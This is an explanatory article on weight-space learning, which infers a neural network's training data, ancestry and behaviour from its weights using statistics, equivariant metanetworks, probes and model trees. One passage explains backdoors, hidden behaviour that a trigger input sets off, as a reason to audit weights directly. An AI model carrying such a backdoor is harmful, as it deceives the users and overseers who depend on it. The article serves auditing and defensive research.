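# Inferring a neural network's training data, ancestry and behaviour from its weights

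## Undocumented models and what their weights contain

A trained neural network is stored mostly as a long list of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Anyone who downloads the network gets all of them. Weight-space learning is the branch of machine learning that treats weights as data and tries to infer from them how a network was made and how it behaves. Much of the practical interest in it comes from the state of public hubs, websites such as Hugging Face where anyone can upload and download trained models.

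Suppose that a user of such a hub wants a model that recognises birds in photographs and finds a promising file, but it has a cryptic name and no description, and the uploader does not answer messages. The user would like to know what data the model was trained on, which would help in judging whether it knows birds at all. They would also like to know which earlier model it was made from, because building on a model may breach the licence of the original or of its training data. Finally, they would like to know what the model does, including on inputs they would never think of trying, because that determines whether the file is safe to use. Most work on reading weights tries to answer one of these questions, about training data, ancestry or behaviour.

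### How common the empty description is

Documentation on Hugging Face consists of a free-text model card and structured tags for details such as task, licence and datasets. Estimates of how much documentation is missing vary considerably, mainly because they count different things.

*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) reports that over 60% of Hugging Face models have no information about their ancestry, though its appendix puts the share at about 60%. Of more than 800,000 models, at least 36% had no model card. The researchers used a language model, Llama 3, to read the remaining 510,000 or so cards, and about 35% of those held nothing useful on what the model came from. Together, the two groups make up some 470,000 models. Many of the other cards name only the original model at the head of the family and omit the intermediate one that the uploader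 started from. After reading 500 cards by hand, the researchers guessed that fewer than half of the informative ones identify the immediate parent, which would leave at most about one model in five with its parent on record.

The other figure in circulation, about 23%, understates how much documentation is missing. *What Linear Probes Miss* (Heo, Seo and Yoo, 2026) gives it as the share of Hugging Face models with incomplete or missing documentation, citing *How do Hugging Face Models Document Datasets, Bias, and Licenses?* (Pepe, Nardone and colleagues, 2024). The matching figure in that study is the share of models with no tag for the task they perform, among 159,132 models collected in February 2023. Only 14% of the models had a tag for a training dataset, and 32% specified a licence.

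Newer counts cover a much larger hub and do not suggest that documentation has caught up. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found that 67% of 1.86 million models had a card, with a median length of 238 words. *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025) found that just over 31% had none in March 2025. By 2026 the hub had grown to 2,942,466 public models in the snapshot collected for *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), more than eighteen times the number in February 2023.

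Documentation is often incomplete even for heavily downloaded models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026 had a card. But when Pepe and colleagues read the cards of 389 heavily downloaded models, 42% had no information about training data. Erfan and colleagues kept only the models with more than 100 downloads and still found the fields for limitations and responsible use thinly filled or empty. Undocumented models may mostly be ones that nobody uses, since the median model in the 2023 collection had no downloads and only about 3% of the models in the 2026 snapshot had more than 100. However, some of the unused models may be unused because nobody can tell what they are.

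### The numbers in the file

A typical network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers x, by a matrix W, applies a simple fixed function to the result, and passes the output to the next layer. The weights are the entries of these matrices. Each row of a matrix produces one output number, and the unit that computes it is called a neuron. Neurons between the input and the final output are called hidden. ViT-B, an image-model design common in this literature, has about 85 million weights.

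Training starts from some initial values and adjusts them step by step to reduce the average error on a dataset. The final weights therefore depend on the data, the starting values, and chance factors such as the order of the examples, which is why the file can contain evidence relevant to the user's questions. Together with the architecture (the arrangement and sizes of the layers), the weights also determine what the network computes for every possible input, though people may not be able to work this out by inspecting them.

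Few people train from scratch. An organisation with large computing resources trains a base model on broad data, and others fine-tune it, which means that they continue the training on a smaller and usually more specific dataset. Full fine-tuning may change every weight. A cheaper and very common method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the base weights frozen and adds to selected layers the product of two thin matrices, B and A. The rank of a matrix is the number of its independent rows, and the rank of BA cannot exceed the number of columns in B. With a single column, the update to a layer of three inputs and three outputs might be

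$$
BA=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3&0&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&0&-1\\0&0&0\\6&0&-2\end{pmatrix}.
$$

Every row of the result is a multiple of (3, 0, −1), so the rank is 1, and six learned numbers determine all nine entries. The saving is small here, but for a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, a rank-1 product needs 2,000 numbers instead of a million. Doubling B and halving A changes the stored numbers but not their product, which is a good reason to multiply the two matrices before comparing LoRA models, as *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* (Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues, 2024) does.

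The product BA is also the simplest example of a displacement, the fine-tuned weights minus those of the base model:

$$
\Delta = W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{base}}.
$$

The displacement, meaning the fine-tuned weights minus the base model's weights, is also called the task vector or weight difference. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Reference Matters*, point out that LoRA requires no subtraction, because BA is already the displacement. With full fine-tuning, computing the displacement also requires the base model's weights or a stand-in for them, so studying what fine-tuning changed usually means already knowing or assuming which model was fine-tuned.

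A fine-tuned model can itself be fine-tuned, which produces families of related models. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen define a model tree as a family with a base model at its root, in which every other model has exactly one parent, the model it was fine-tuned from. A model's lineage is the chain from that model back to the root. Two models can share an architecture without being related. DINO and MAE, for example, are both ViT-B image models, but they were trained separately, so each is the root of its own tree. A merged model, made by averaging the weights of two others, has two parents and so does not fit this definition.

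The family of IBM's language model granite-3.1 had 147 members over five generations when Laufer and colleagues took their snapshot. Their looser definition of a family also includes quantisations, which are copies stored at lower numerical precision and make up thirteen of the base model's eighteen direct children. They drew the family from metadata, so it omits any descendant whose uploader left the parent-model field blank. Reconstructing a tree from the weights is a separate problem, and it is worth solving because a few large trees hold a big share of public models.

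### Two orderings of one network

A network with 85 million weights is too large to read by eye, so the usual approach is to train a metanetwork, a model that takes another model's weights as input and predicts something about that model. The metanetwork is trained on networks for which the answer is already known, such as classifiers paired with the categories of images they learned from. Each of these networks is one training example.

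The trouble is that weights can differ for reasons that have nothing to do with the answer. Take a tiny network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. Its first layer has the matrix W₁ and its second the matrix W₂, and the fixed function between them replaces negative values by zero:

$$
W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}5&4\end{pmatrix}.
$$

For the input (1, 1) the hidden neurons take the values 3 and 2, and the output is 5·3 + 4·2 = 23. Now list the two hidden neurons in the opposite order. The rows of the first matrix change places, and so do the columns of the second:

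$$
W_1'=\begin{pmatrix}3&-1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2'=\begin{pmatrix}4&5\end{pmatrix}.
$$

The hidden values are now 2 and 3, and the output is again 4·2 + 5·3 = 23. The outputs match for any other input too, because the sum has the same terms in a different order. But each of the six positions in the file now holds a different number, so a metanetwork that compared the files entry by entry would treat them as quite different models.

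Reordering the hidden neurons in a layer, along with their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged, a property called permutation symmetry. Ten hidden neurons can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, and real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons. In *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this perhaps the most studied form of redundancy in weights and list others. In a layer followed by batch normalisation, an operation that rescales values to a standard range, multiplying the incoming weights by a positive constant changes nothing downstream. Researchers use the term nuisance variation for weight differences that are irrelevant to the property they want to predict. Horwitz and colleagues include the starting weights as another source of this variation, so a shared ancestor is useful because models descended from it start from the same weights.

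Probes are one way to deal with this. In this literature, a probe is a learned input vector u that one sends through a weight matrix or a whole network, using the response as a description of that matrix or network. The vector need not resemble any real input, because training adjusts its entries together with the rest of the metanetwork to make the responses informative. In the toy example, the probe (1, 1) gives the response (3, 2) from W₁ and (2, 3) from W₁′. Only the order of the two values differs, which is a smaller change than six changed entries. If the probe goes through the whole network, both versions give the same response, 23.

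The probes described here share a name with the linear probes used in interpretability research but work differently. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on one model's activations, the intermediate values the model computes while processing an input. For example, a researcher might collect the activations for thousands of sentences and train a classifier to separate the true sentences from the false ones. The probes described here use the same small set of learned inputs on many models to predict something about each model.

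### Reading the weights or running the model

The user with the bird file could run it on some photographs, and this is often the right thing to do. Reading the weights is useful when running the model is difficult or uninformative.

One difficulty is finding suitable inputs. If the model returns fifty unlabelled scores, working out what they stand for requires pictures of everything the model might have learned to recognise. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen make a similar criticism of an earlier method for identifying a model's parent. The method compares models through their gradients (the sensitivity of their outputs to small changes), so it has to pass sample data through each model, and suitable samples are often unavailable. Comparing the weights directly requires no sample data.

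Hidden triggers are a more serious problem. A backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 1.25 × 10¹⁴ candidates. A tester who tried a million per second would need about four years to try them all, and would also have to recognise the misbehaviour. The changes that produce a backdoor are in the weights even if the trigger never appears. An auditor can therefore look for them without guessing the trigger, though they may be hard to distinguish from the changes made by ordinary fine-tuning.

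The computing resources needed to examine models matter little for one model but a great deal for a hub of nearly three million. Heo and colleagues note that testing a model to establish its properties is typically resource-intensive. Some operations on weights require less computation. In a timing test on simulated collections of ViT models, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen computed the distances between all pairs of 10,000 models in about five minutes on an ordinary processor and 35 seconds on a graphics card. They concede that storing and comparing millions of models would still take substantial resources.

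Running a model, by contrast, gives direct evidence. Testing it on two hundred labelled bird photographs measures how often it is right on those photographs, while a metanetwork can only guess, based on other models whose answers were known. The guess also tends to be about something slightly different from what the user cares about. Horwitz and colleagues, for instance, predict the categories in a model's training data as a proxy for the concepts it can recognise or generate, but a model may have been trained on thousands of bird images and still be bad at telling birds apart. Behaviour also depends on things outside the weights, such as the instructions a language model receives or the way an application crops its images. Many commercial models are available only through a chatbot or a programming interface, so outsiders can run them but cannot read their weights.

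Analysing a network's weights and running it overlap somewhat, since sending a probe through the whole network runs it on an artificial input. If test data is available for a single downloaded model, there is little reason to prefer analysing the weights. Analysing them becomes more useful when there are thousands of candidate models, or when the concern is an input that nobody has thought to try.

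## Predicting properties of models trained from scratch, 2020–2023

For the first large studies of this kind, researchers trained thousands of small image classifiers themselves instead of using public models. They started each network from its own random values and recorded how they trained it, so they knew the right answer for every network and could check whether a metanetwork recovered it from the weights. In security research, Ateniese and colleagues had inferred facts about undisclosed training data from simpler kinds of model in 2015, but nobody had tried this on a large collection of neural networks.

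### Two studies from February 2020

In *Classifying the classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) trained 16,000 convolutional networks, image models that slide small grids of weights, called filters, across a picture. For each training run, they randomly chose settings including the dataset (one of five), the optimiser (the rule for updating weights), the batch size (the number of examples used in each update) and the method for choosing the starting weights. Each network had between about 20,000 and 390,000 weights.

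Of these networks, 3,000 shared one architecture with 92,868 weights. Eilertsen and colleagues discarded the runs that had failed to learn, then trained a separate metanetwork to predict each of six settings from the full list of weights. The metanetworks were fairly accurate for every setting except batch size. Surprisingly, a linear classifier was almost as accurate using only summary statistics for each layer, such as means and percentiles. The most useful statistics for identifying the dataset described how sharply neighbouring weights differ in the first layer's filters. This makes sense because those filters respond to edges, and different image collections have different kinds of edges.

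They also gave the metanetwork only 5,000 consecutive weights from a random position in the network, on average about 5% of the total, and it still did far better than chance. The initialisation scheme, optimiser and activation function were generally easier to recover than the dataset, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to know what a model was trained on.

In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) used a network's weights to predict how well it performs, rather than how it was made. They trained about 120,000 very small convolutional networks, roughly 30,000 on each of four image datasets, with only 4,970 weights per network. The best method was a simple one that later researchers call StatNN. It treats each layer's main weights and its biases (constants added to the layer's outputs) as two separate lists, and reduces each list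 to seven numbers: the mean, variance, minimum, maximum and three quartiles. Four layers with two lists each give 4 × 2 × 7 = 56 numbers per network.

The four entries of the matrix W₁ from the toy network above, which are 1, 2, 3 and −1, have mean 1.25, variance 2.19, minimum −1, quartiles 0.5, 1.5 and 2.25, and maximum 3. Listing the hidden neurons in the other order changes none of these statistics, so neuron order doesn't affect StatNN. However, very different networks can have the same statistics. Swapping the entries 2 and −1 leaves all seven unchanged but lowers the output for the input (1, 1) from 23 to 20.

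The 56 numbers then go to gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree makes a prediction through a series of threshold tests, such as whether the variance of the last layer exceeds some value. Gradient boosting fits many small trees one after another, each to the errors that remain after the previous ones, and adds up their outputs.

Unterthiner and colleagues scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. StatNN scored between 0.984 and 0.993 on the four datasets. The same trees did slightly worse with all 4,970 raw weights (0.970 to 0.989) and clearly worse with the training settings alone (0.918 to 0.935). The researchers used only one training run per combination of settings so that near-duplicates would not end up in both the training and the test data, a flaw they suspected in earlier work on a similar problem.

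The task behind these scores may be easier than it sounds. Many of the networks never got beyond chance accuracy, so part of the job is to tell failed runs from successful ones. For networks trained on greyscale CIFAR-10 images with two of the optimisers, the largest bias in the last layer was enough to do this, since it was below 0.1 in the networks stuck near chance and above 0.1 in all the others.

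When Unterthiner and colleagues applied a predictor trained on one dataset's networks to those of another, its absolute estimates were off, but it could still rank the networks. Its rankings scored from 0.60 to 0.80 on Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. On 216 much larger networks, a version using only last-layer statistics scored between 0.28 and 0.59, which is better than chance but too low to rely on for choosing a model. They acknowledged that testing a network on held-out data would probably be a very strong alternative, and said their main aim was to understand how training shapes weights.

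Classifiers identified a network's training data less accurately when there were more possible sources. *MLDS* (2021) reports classifiers trained to identify the source from a network's weights, with 1,000 example networks per source. A small neural network was right 99% to 100% of the time with five sources and 46% of the time with a hundred, still far above the 1% expected from guessing. A random forest (another method built from decision trees) dropped from at least 99% to 5%.

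### Making a metanetwork indifferent to neuron order

StatNN handles reordered neurons by discarding all information about which weight connects which neurons. Researchers looked for ways to keep that information without being misled by the neurons' order.

One response was to learn the summary instead of choosing it by hand. In 2021 Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth proposed training a network, without labels, to turn weights into an embedding, which is a shorter list of numbers. A later version from Schürholt's group cuts each layer's matrix into rows, divides these into pieces of equal length and feeds them in as a sequence. An encoder compresses the pieces, a decoder rebuilds the weights from the result, and training reduces the difference between the rebuilt and original weights. A simple predictor can then use the embedding to estimate the model's properties. To deal with neuron order,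 these methods can also train on copies of the same network with its neurons reordered. This encourages the encoder to give the copies similar embeddings but does not guarantee it, and training can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible orderings. An embedding trained for reconstruction also has to preserve irrelevant details of the weights, so two models' embeddings can be close together for no meaningful reason. In *WeightCLIP*, Asefaw, Tzevelekakis and colleagues (2026) try to fix this by aligning the embeddings with the models' training data.

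The other response was to build the guarantee into the metanetwork. In *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces*, Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2023) started from permutation symmetry, which Hecht-Nielsen had described in 1990, and worked out every linear layer that respects it when the input networks are plain stacks of fully connected layers. Such a layer is equivariant, meaning that reordering the input network's hidden neurons reorders the layer's output in the same way and changes nothing else.

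A small layer of this type, applied to the toy network, shows how it works. Let r₁ and r₂ be the rows of W₁, which hold the incoming weights of the two hidden neurons, and let w₁ = 5 and w₂ = 4 be their outgoing weights. The layer computes a new row for each neuron i:

$$
r_i' = 2\,r_i + (r_1 + r_2) + w_i\,(1,1).
$$

The sum of the rows is (1, 2) + (3, −1) = (4, 1), so the new rows are

$$
r_1' = (2,4)+(4,1)+(5,5) = (11,10),\qquad r_2' = (6,-2)+(4,1)+(4,4) = (14,3).
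$$

In the reordered version of the network, the neuron with incoming weights (3, −1) and outgoing weight 4 comes first. The sum of the rows is still (4, 1), so the layer again gives that neuron the row (14, 3) and the other neuron the row (11, 10), and only their positions differ. Adding the two rows at the end removes this difference and gives (25, 13) for both versions, which a classifier can use directly.

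This works because the formula uses the same multipliers for every neuron (2 for its own row, 1 for the sum and 1 for the outgoing weight), and because the order of the terms does not affect a sum. An ordinary layer would learn a separate multiplier for each position in the file. In the real metanetwork, training sets the multipliers, and several such layers are stacked with simple non-linear functions between them.

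Deeper networks are harder to handle because reordering the neurons in one hidden layer reorders the rows of one matrix and the columns of the next. Navon and colleagues update each middle matrix using its own entries, the two adjacent matrices, and the first and last matrices of the network. Any other matrix shares no neurons with the one being updated, so there is no meaningful way to match their rows, and it contributes only the sum of its entries multiplied by a learned number.

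They also proved that a metanetwork built like this can approximate what the input network computes on a given input, so respecting the symmetry does not prevent it from capturing the network's behaviour. In their experiments, this design did much better than training on reordered copies of the networks or first trying to put their neurons into a common order. They did not account for other symmetries, such as rescaling.

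Zhou and colleagues developed permutation-equivariant metanetworks in the same year. Lim and colleagues, and then Kofinas and colleagues, instead represented networks as graphs, with neurons as nodes and weights as the connections between them. A graph's nodes have no order, so the ordering problem disappears, and networks of different shapes can be represented in the same format. Neural Graphs, the method of Kofinas and colleagues, processes the graph with a transformer, and how strongly the transformer relates two neurons depends on the weight that connects them.

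### Sending learned inputs through the whole network

All of these methods inspect the weights without running the network. The alternative is to probe the whole network by running it on chosen inputs and examining its outputs. Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning*, compare these options to those of a computer security analyst, who can either read an unknown program's code or run it. Herrmann, Faccio and Schmidhuber (2024), who studied recurrent networks, called probing the functionalist approach and reading the weights the mechanistic approach.

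The procedure starts with k probes, p₁ to pₖ, each with the format of a normal input. Every network f in the training collection processes all of them, and a classifier C makes its prediction from the combined outputs:

$$
\hat y = C\big(f(p_1), f(p_2), \ldots, f(p_k)\big).
$$

Training adjusts C and the probes together, while the networks under study stay fixed.

As with the toy network, neuron order does not matter here, because the classifier receives only the outputs. But the inputs and outputs must be in the same order across the collection, so that the third input is the same pixel for every network and the third score refers to the same category.

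Kahana and colleagues first tested this basic version on two kinds of task, using 64 or 128 probes. In one, each network had learned to reproduce a single small picture of a handwritten digit or an item of clothing by outputting the brightness at any given position, and the classifier had to identify what the picture showed. The other was to predict the accuracy of small convolutional networks, including those that Unterthiner and colleagues had trained on greyscale CIFAR-10. For methods that use probes, the results below are for 128 probes.

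| Method | Digits (accuracy) | Clothing (accuracy) | Greyscale CIFAR-10 (τ) | CIFAR-10 Wild Park (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StatNN | 0.398 | 0.418 | 0.914 | 0.719 |
| Neural Graphs, no probes | 0.923 | 0.727 | 0.935 | 0.817 |
| Neural Graphs with probes | 0.976 | 0.745 | 0.938 | 0.885 |
| Basic probing | 0.955 | 0.808 | 0.936 | 0.889 |
| ProbeGen | 0.984 | 0.877 | 0.957 | 0.932 |

Basic probing beat the graph method without probes on every task, though only barely on greyscale CIFAR-10. StatNN was good at ranking the networks trained on greyscale CIFAR-10 by accuracy but bad at identifying what a picture showed, presumably because a picture's content depends on how the weights are arranged as well as on their distribution.

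But when Kahana and colleagues replaced the learned probes with random inputs and trained only the classifier, the results were about as good. For clothing they were better, at 85.6% with 128 random probes against 80.8% with learned ones. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, in which the learned probes picked up peculiarities of the training networks that did not carry over to new ones.

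ProbeGen, their improved method, restricts the probes by producing them all with one shared generator G. Each probe has its own learned code zᵢ, which G turns into the input pᵢ = G(zᵢ). Sharing the generator makes a pattern useful for one probe available to the others. For image models, G uses convolutional layers, which encourage the local structure found in images without requiring any real images.

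The generator is also linear, with several layers but no non-linear functions between them. The extra layers do not let G produce anything that a single layer could not, because the product of several matrices is just another matrix, but they do affect which solution training reaches. Arora and colleagues had earlier found that training a stack of linear layers has a regularising effect, meaning that it tends to avoid overly complicated solutions. Adding non-linear functions between the layers made ProbeGen overfit more and perform worse.

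ProbeGen performed best on all four tasks and needed between 30 and 1,000 times fewer arithmetic operations than the other leading methods. But its advantage over random probes is smaller than it looks in the table, at about two percentage points for clothing. The picture tasks also suit probing unusually well, because each probe is a position and the response is the brightness there, so 128 probes reveal 128 points of the picture. ProbeGen's improvement over basic probing was smaller on the accuracy tasks, which are closer to what a user of a public hub would need.

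### Why large fine-tuned models were out of reach

The networks in these studies were tiny. A ViT-B image model has about 17,000 times as many weights as one of Unterthiner and colleagues' networks. Horwitz and colleagues add that existing test collections consist mainly of networks trained from random starting values, while model hubs contain many models fine-tuned from a few common ancestors. Good results on the standard tests therefore don't show whether a method works on the models that people download.

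The immediate obstacle for graph methods was computation, which grows with the square of the number of neurons. When Horwitz and colleagues tried Neural Graphs on fine-tuned ViT models, they had to restrict it to a single layer and shrink the metanetwork's internal size to fit it on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Its predictions of the training categories were close to random. This is weak evidence against graph methods in general, because Horwitz and colleagues were developing a competing method, adapted the reduced version themselves and left its scores out of their tables. It does show that Neural Graphs could not simply be scaled up. StatNN can handle large models, but it scored only between 0.50 and 0.63 on the same kind of task, where guessing gives 0.50.

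Whole-network probing takes less compute, but Horwitz and colleagues did not include it among their baselines, so its failure on large models is less well established. They object that it treats the model as a black box and cannot examine individual layers. It is also hard to use on a model hub, because outputs do not correspond from one model to the next. Two bird classifiers may list their species in different orders, and a third model may have no bird categories. Methods that read weights avoid this problem, but nobody had made them work at the necessary size. Han and colleagues' March 2026 survey still lists scaling to large models as an open question.

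## Why models with a common ancestor are easier to compare

Unlike the networks in the early collections, many models on a public hub start from the same weights. Models fine-tuned from the same parent, called siblings, start out identical except for any newly added layers, and they stay similar if fine-tuning changes little. Later methods for reading large models depend on this similarity.

### What cancels between siblings

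Take a single layer and write its fine-tuned weights as

$$
W = W_0 + \Delta,
$$

where W₀ is the base model's matrix and Δ is the displacement. For two siblings A and B, the difference is

$$
W_A - W_B = (W_0 + \Delta_A) - (W_0 + \Delta_B) = \Delta_A - \Delta_B.
$$

The base weights drop out, so nobody needs to know them to compare the siblings. They do not drop out if model C comes from a different base model with weights V₀:

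$$
W_A - W_C = (W_0 - V_0) + (\Delta_A - \Delta_C).
$$

The norm of a matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, measures its size. Suppose each base matrix has norm 30 and each displacement has norm 1. Siblings then differ by at most 1 + 1 = 2. If the two base matrices are orthogonal (at right angles), the distance between them is √(30² + 30²) ≈ 42.4. The displacements can change this by at most 2, so almost all of the difference between A and C existed before fine-tuning.

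It is reasonable to assume that unrelated matrices are orthogonal. The cosine of the angle between two matrices is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are orthogonal. For two random 768 × 768 matrices, a size found in ViT-B, it is typically about 0.001. Trained matrices are not random, but there is little reason to expect two that were trained separately to line up entry by entry.

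A linear classifier, the simplest kind of metanetwork, multiplies each entry of W by a learned number, adds up the results and then adds a constant b. If C is the matrix of learned numbers and ⟨C, W⟩ is the sum of the products, the score is

$$
s(W) = \langle C, W\rangle + b = \langle C, \Delta\rangle + \big(\langle C, W_0\rangle + b\big).
$$

Within a tree, the base weights contribute the same amount for every model, so training can adjust b to cancel it. If 500 models have 500 different starting points, no single value of b works for all of them. A classifier with far more parameters than training examples can then memorise the training models by their starting weights, which does not help it classify a new model.

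Cancelling the base weights is not enough, because similar training data must also produce similar displacements. A step of gradient descent, the basic training method, subtracts a small multiple η of the gradient, the direction in which the loss (the average error) rises fastest. Shin and colleagues write out the first step for two siblings, which gives

$$
W_A - W_B = -\eta\,\big[\nabla L_A(\theta_0) - \nabla L_B(\theta_0)\big].
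$$

At the first training step, both siblings' gradients are computed at the same weights θ₀, so only the tasks can make them differ. Suppose each sibling learns 25 equally large categories, 24 of them shared, and both start with the same output layer and use all their training data at each step. The shared categories contribute equally to both gradients, so their contributions cancel when one gradient is subtracted from the other. The remaining difference comes from the one category that differs, such as birds in one model and cats in the other. From the second step on, the siblings have different weights, so the cancellation is only approximate.

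Comparing weights position by position fails for unrelated networks. Learning about birds might mainly change row 12 of a matrix in one network and row 600 in another, because the neurons that respond to feathers are in different places. Subtracting each network's own starting weights would not fix this. In the toy network from the first section, W₁ has a norm of about 3.9. Swapping the network's two neurons gives a copy whose W₁ is about 5.1 away from the original, even though both networks compute exactly the same function.

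Models with a common ancestor inherit the order of its neurons along with its weights, and some evidence suggests they keep that order. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports an attempt to realign the neurons within each attention head (a subunit of a layer) across language models from different fine-tuning runs. The method left every neuron in place, though it might have missed a better arrangement.

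### How far fine-tuned relatives drift apart

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, measured how close fine-tuned networks stay. They used ResNet-50, an image network, and four datasets: chest X-rays, photographs, clip art and quick sketches. On each dataset, they trained two networks from weights pre-trained on the photographs in ImageNet and two from random weights. The table shows the distances between the networks' weights.

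| Training images | Two fine-tuned networks | Two networks from random starts | Fine-tuned and pre-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 193 | 815 | 165 |
| Clip art | 178 | 822 | 157 |
| Sketches | 219 | 777 | 195 |
| Chest X-rays | 200 | 255 | 237 |

On the first three datasets, the networks from random starts were about four times as far apart as the fine-tuned ones, but on the X-rays the ratio was only about 1.3. The X-ray networks from random starts also moved much less from their initial weights than their counterparts on the other datasets. This may explain the smaller ratio, since unrelated networks with small weights can't be very far apart. Using one fixed distance to decide whether any two networks are related would therefore be risky.

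On the same three datasets, two networks fine-tuned on identical images were further from each other than a fine-tuned network was from the pre-trained one. Part of that distance may come from the output layers, which started from random values, and the rest is presumably due to chance. A short distance is therefore good evidence of a common ancestor, but it doesn't show which of the remaining differences come from the training data, so a metanetwork still has to learn that from examples.

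Neyshabur and colleagues also tested the networks on the straight line between two trained networks with weights θ_A and θ_B:

$$
\theta_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_A + \lambda\,\theta_B, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.
$$

At λ = ½, this is the plain average of the two networks. Averaging two good networks usually gives a bad one, and the researchers call the rise in error along the line a barrier. They found clear barriers between networks from random starts but generally none between fine-tuned networks, where some intermediate networks were slightly better than the networks at both ends. For the pair fine-tuned on photographs, the error rate averaged 21.1% and typically varied by less than 0.4 percentage points. The researchers say such pairs are in the same basin. A basin is roughly a region that contains the straight line between any two of its points, with nearly constant error inside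 and higher error just outside.

Pairs of models fine-tuned on different image sets, such as clip art and photographs, also seemed to share a basin, with accuracy rising towards the middle of the line between their weights. These pairs are more like siblings on a public hub, which usually have different training data, although the image sets all had the same 345 categories.

Sharing starting weights was not enough to keep two networks in the same basin. When Neyshabur and colleagues trained two networks from identical random weights, the barrier between them was slightly smaller but still large. The starting weights cancel here too, so cancellation cannot explain why fine-tuned networks stay in one basin. A likely explanation is that small chance differences early in training send networks towards different solutions, whereas a pre-trained network has already settled on one. Consistent with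 this, they also found that early checkpoints from the pre-training run were still outside the basin where the run ended.

The evidence for language models is similar but less tidy. In *Knowledge is a Region in Weight Space for Finetuned Language Models*, Gueta, Venezian and colleagues (2023) found that models fine-tuned on the same dataset form a tight cluster, while models fine-tuned on different datasets for the same task form a looser one. This clustering is more useful to an auditor than closeness alone because it links a model's position in weight space to its training data. They also report that other points inside these regions correspond to models that perform well, and that fine-tuning from the centre of a region was at least as effective as starting from the pre-trained model on 11 of 12 datasets, with an average improvement in accuracy of 3.06.

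However, a language model's descendants may not all end up in one basin. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* found that models fine-tuned on tasks such as recognising paraphrases and judging whether sentences are grammatical fell into a small number of basins. Models in the same basin tended to generalise similarly to unfamiliar kinds of data. Some of the variation within a tree may therefore reflect differences in behaviour that knowing the training dataset would not reveal.

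Model editing gives more direct evidence that displacements contain information about the task. In *Editing models with task arithmetic* (2023), Ilharco and colleagues treated the displacement as a vector to add to or subtract from a model's weights. According to Shin and colleagues, adding it steers the model towards the corresponding task and subtracting it steers the model away. This would not work if displacements were mostly noise.

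The weights of models fine-tuned from the same base also seem to have a fairly simple structure when the tasks are alike. In *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned one image-generating model more than 60,000 times, each time to depict a different person. They modelled the resulting weights as a subspace, a flat region with fewer dimensions than the full space of weights, and could sample new customised models from it. This is a very favourable case, because every model has the same base and nearly the same task.

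Shin and colleagues measured distances in the Model Jungle, a test collection of 14,000 fine-tuned image models built by Horwitz and colleagues. The collection includes three trees with the same ViT-B architecture: DINO, MAE and a supervised ViT, which learned from labelled images. In the three layers examined, every model was closer to its own tree's average than to either of the other two averages, so these models can be sorted into trees from their weights alone. But the margin was sometimes much smaller than the gap between 2 and 42 in the example above. In one layer, the farthest MAE model was 21.2 from its own tree's average, and the closest any MAE model came to another tree's average was 36.0.

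### Five hundred siblings and five hundred strangers

Horwitz and colleagues tested whether shared ancestry makes training data easier to predict. They randomly chose 50 categories from CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 categories, and trained 1,000 small image networks (ResNet9s). Each network learned to recognise a random 25 of the 50 categories.

Half of the 1,000 networks formed a tree. They descended from one network that the researchers had trained on 25 other CIFAR-100 categories for a single epoch (one pass through the training images). The other 500 formed a forest, in which each network started from its own random weights and had no relatives.

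For each group, the researchers trained a linear classifier to predict, from just one of a network's weight matrices, which of the 50 categories the network had learned. Each network had learned half of the categories, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifier was right 84.4% of the time for the tree and 50.2% for the forest. An earlier version of the paper, *Representing Model Weights with Language using Tree Experts*, gives 94.0% for the tree and the same 50.2% for the forest. The exact size of the advantage is therefore uncertain, but it is large in both versions.

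Adding models from other trees to the classifier's training data lowered its accuracy on the original tree, even though more training data usually helps. Accuracy fell from 84.4% to 75.2%, 68.6% and 72.4% in the three mixtures tested, so the harm did not grow steadily. In a later experiment on larger networks, adding models from the same tree improved accuracy.

They also found that a separate classifier for each tree did better than one shared by all. They show this result only in a graph, and they call the networks ResNet9s in the text but ViTs in the caption. Shin and colleagues give figures for four trees of large models, using a more elaborate metanetwork on the raw weights. Separate metanetworks averaged 85.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the trees shared the metanetwork's main component. Sharing reduced accuracy most for MAE, from 81.3% to 74.4%.

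Models with a common ancestor may be easier to compare partly because different model trees use the same layer for different purposes. Horwitz and colleagues found that the most informative layer for predicting training categories differed between MAE and the supervised ViT, although the two have the same architecture. A classifier shared across trees would then have to learn several unrelated rules for interpreting the same weight matrix.

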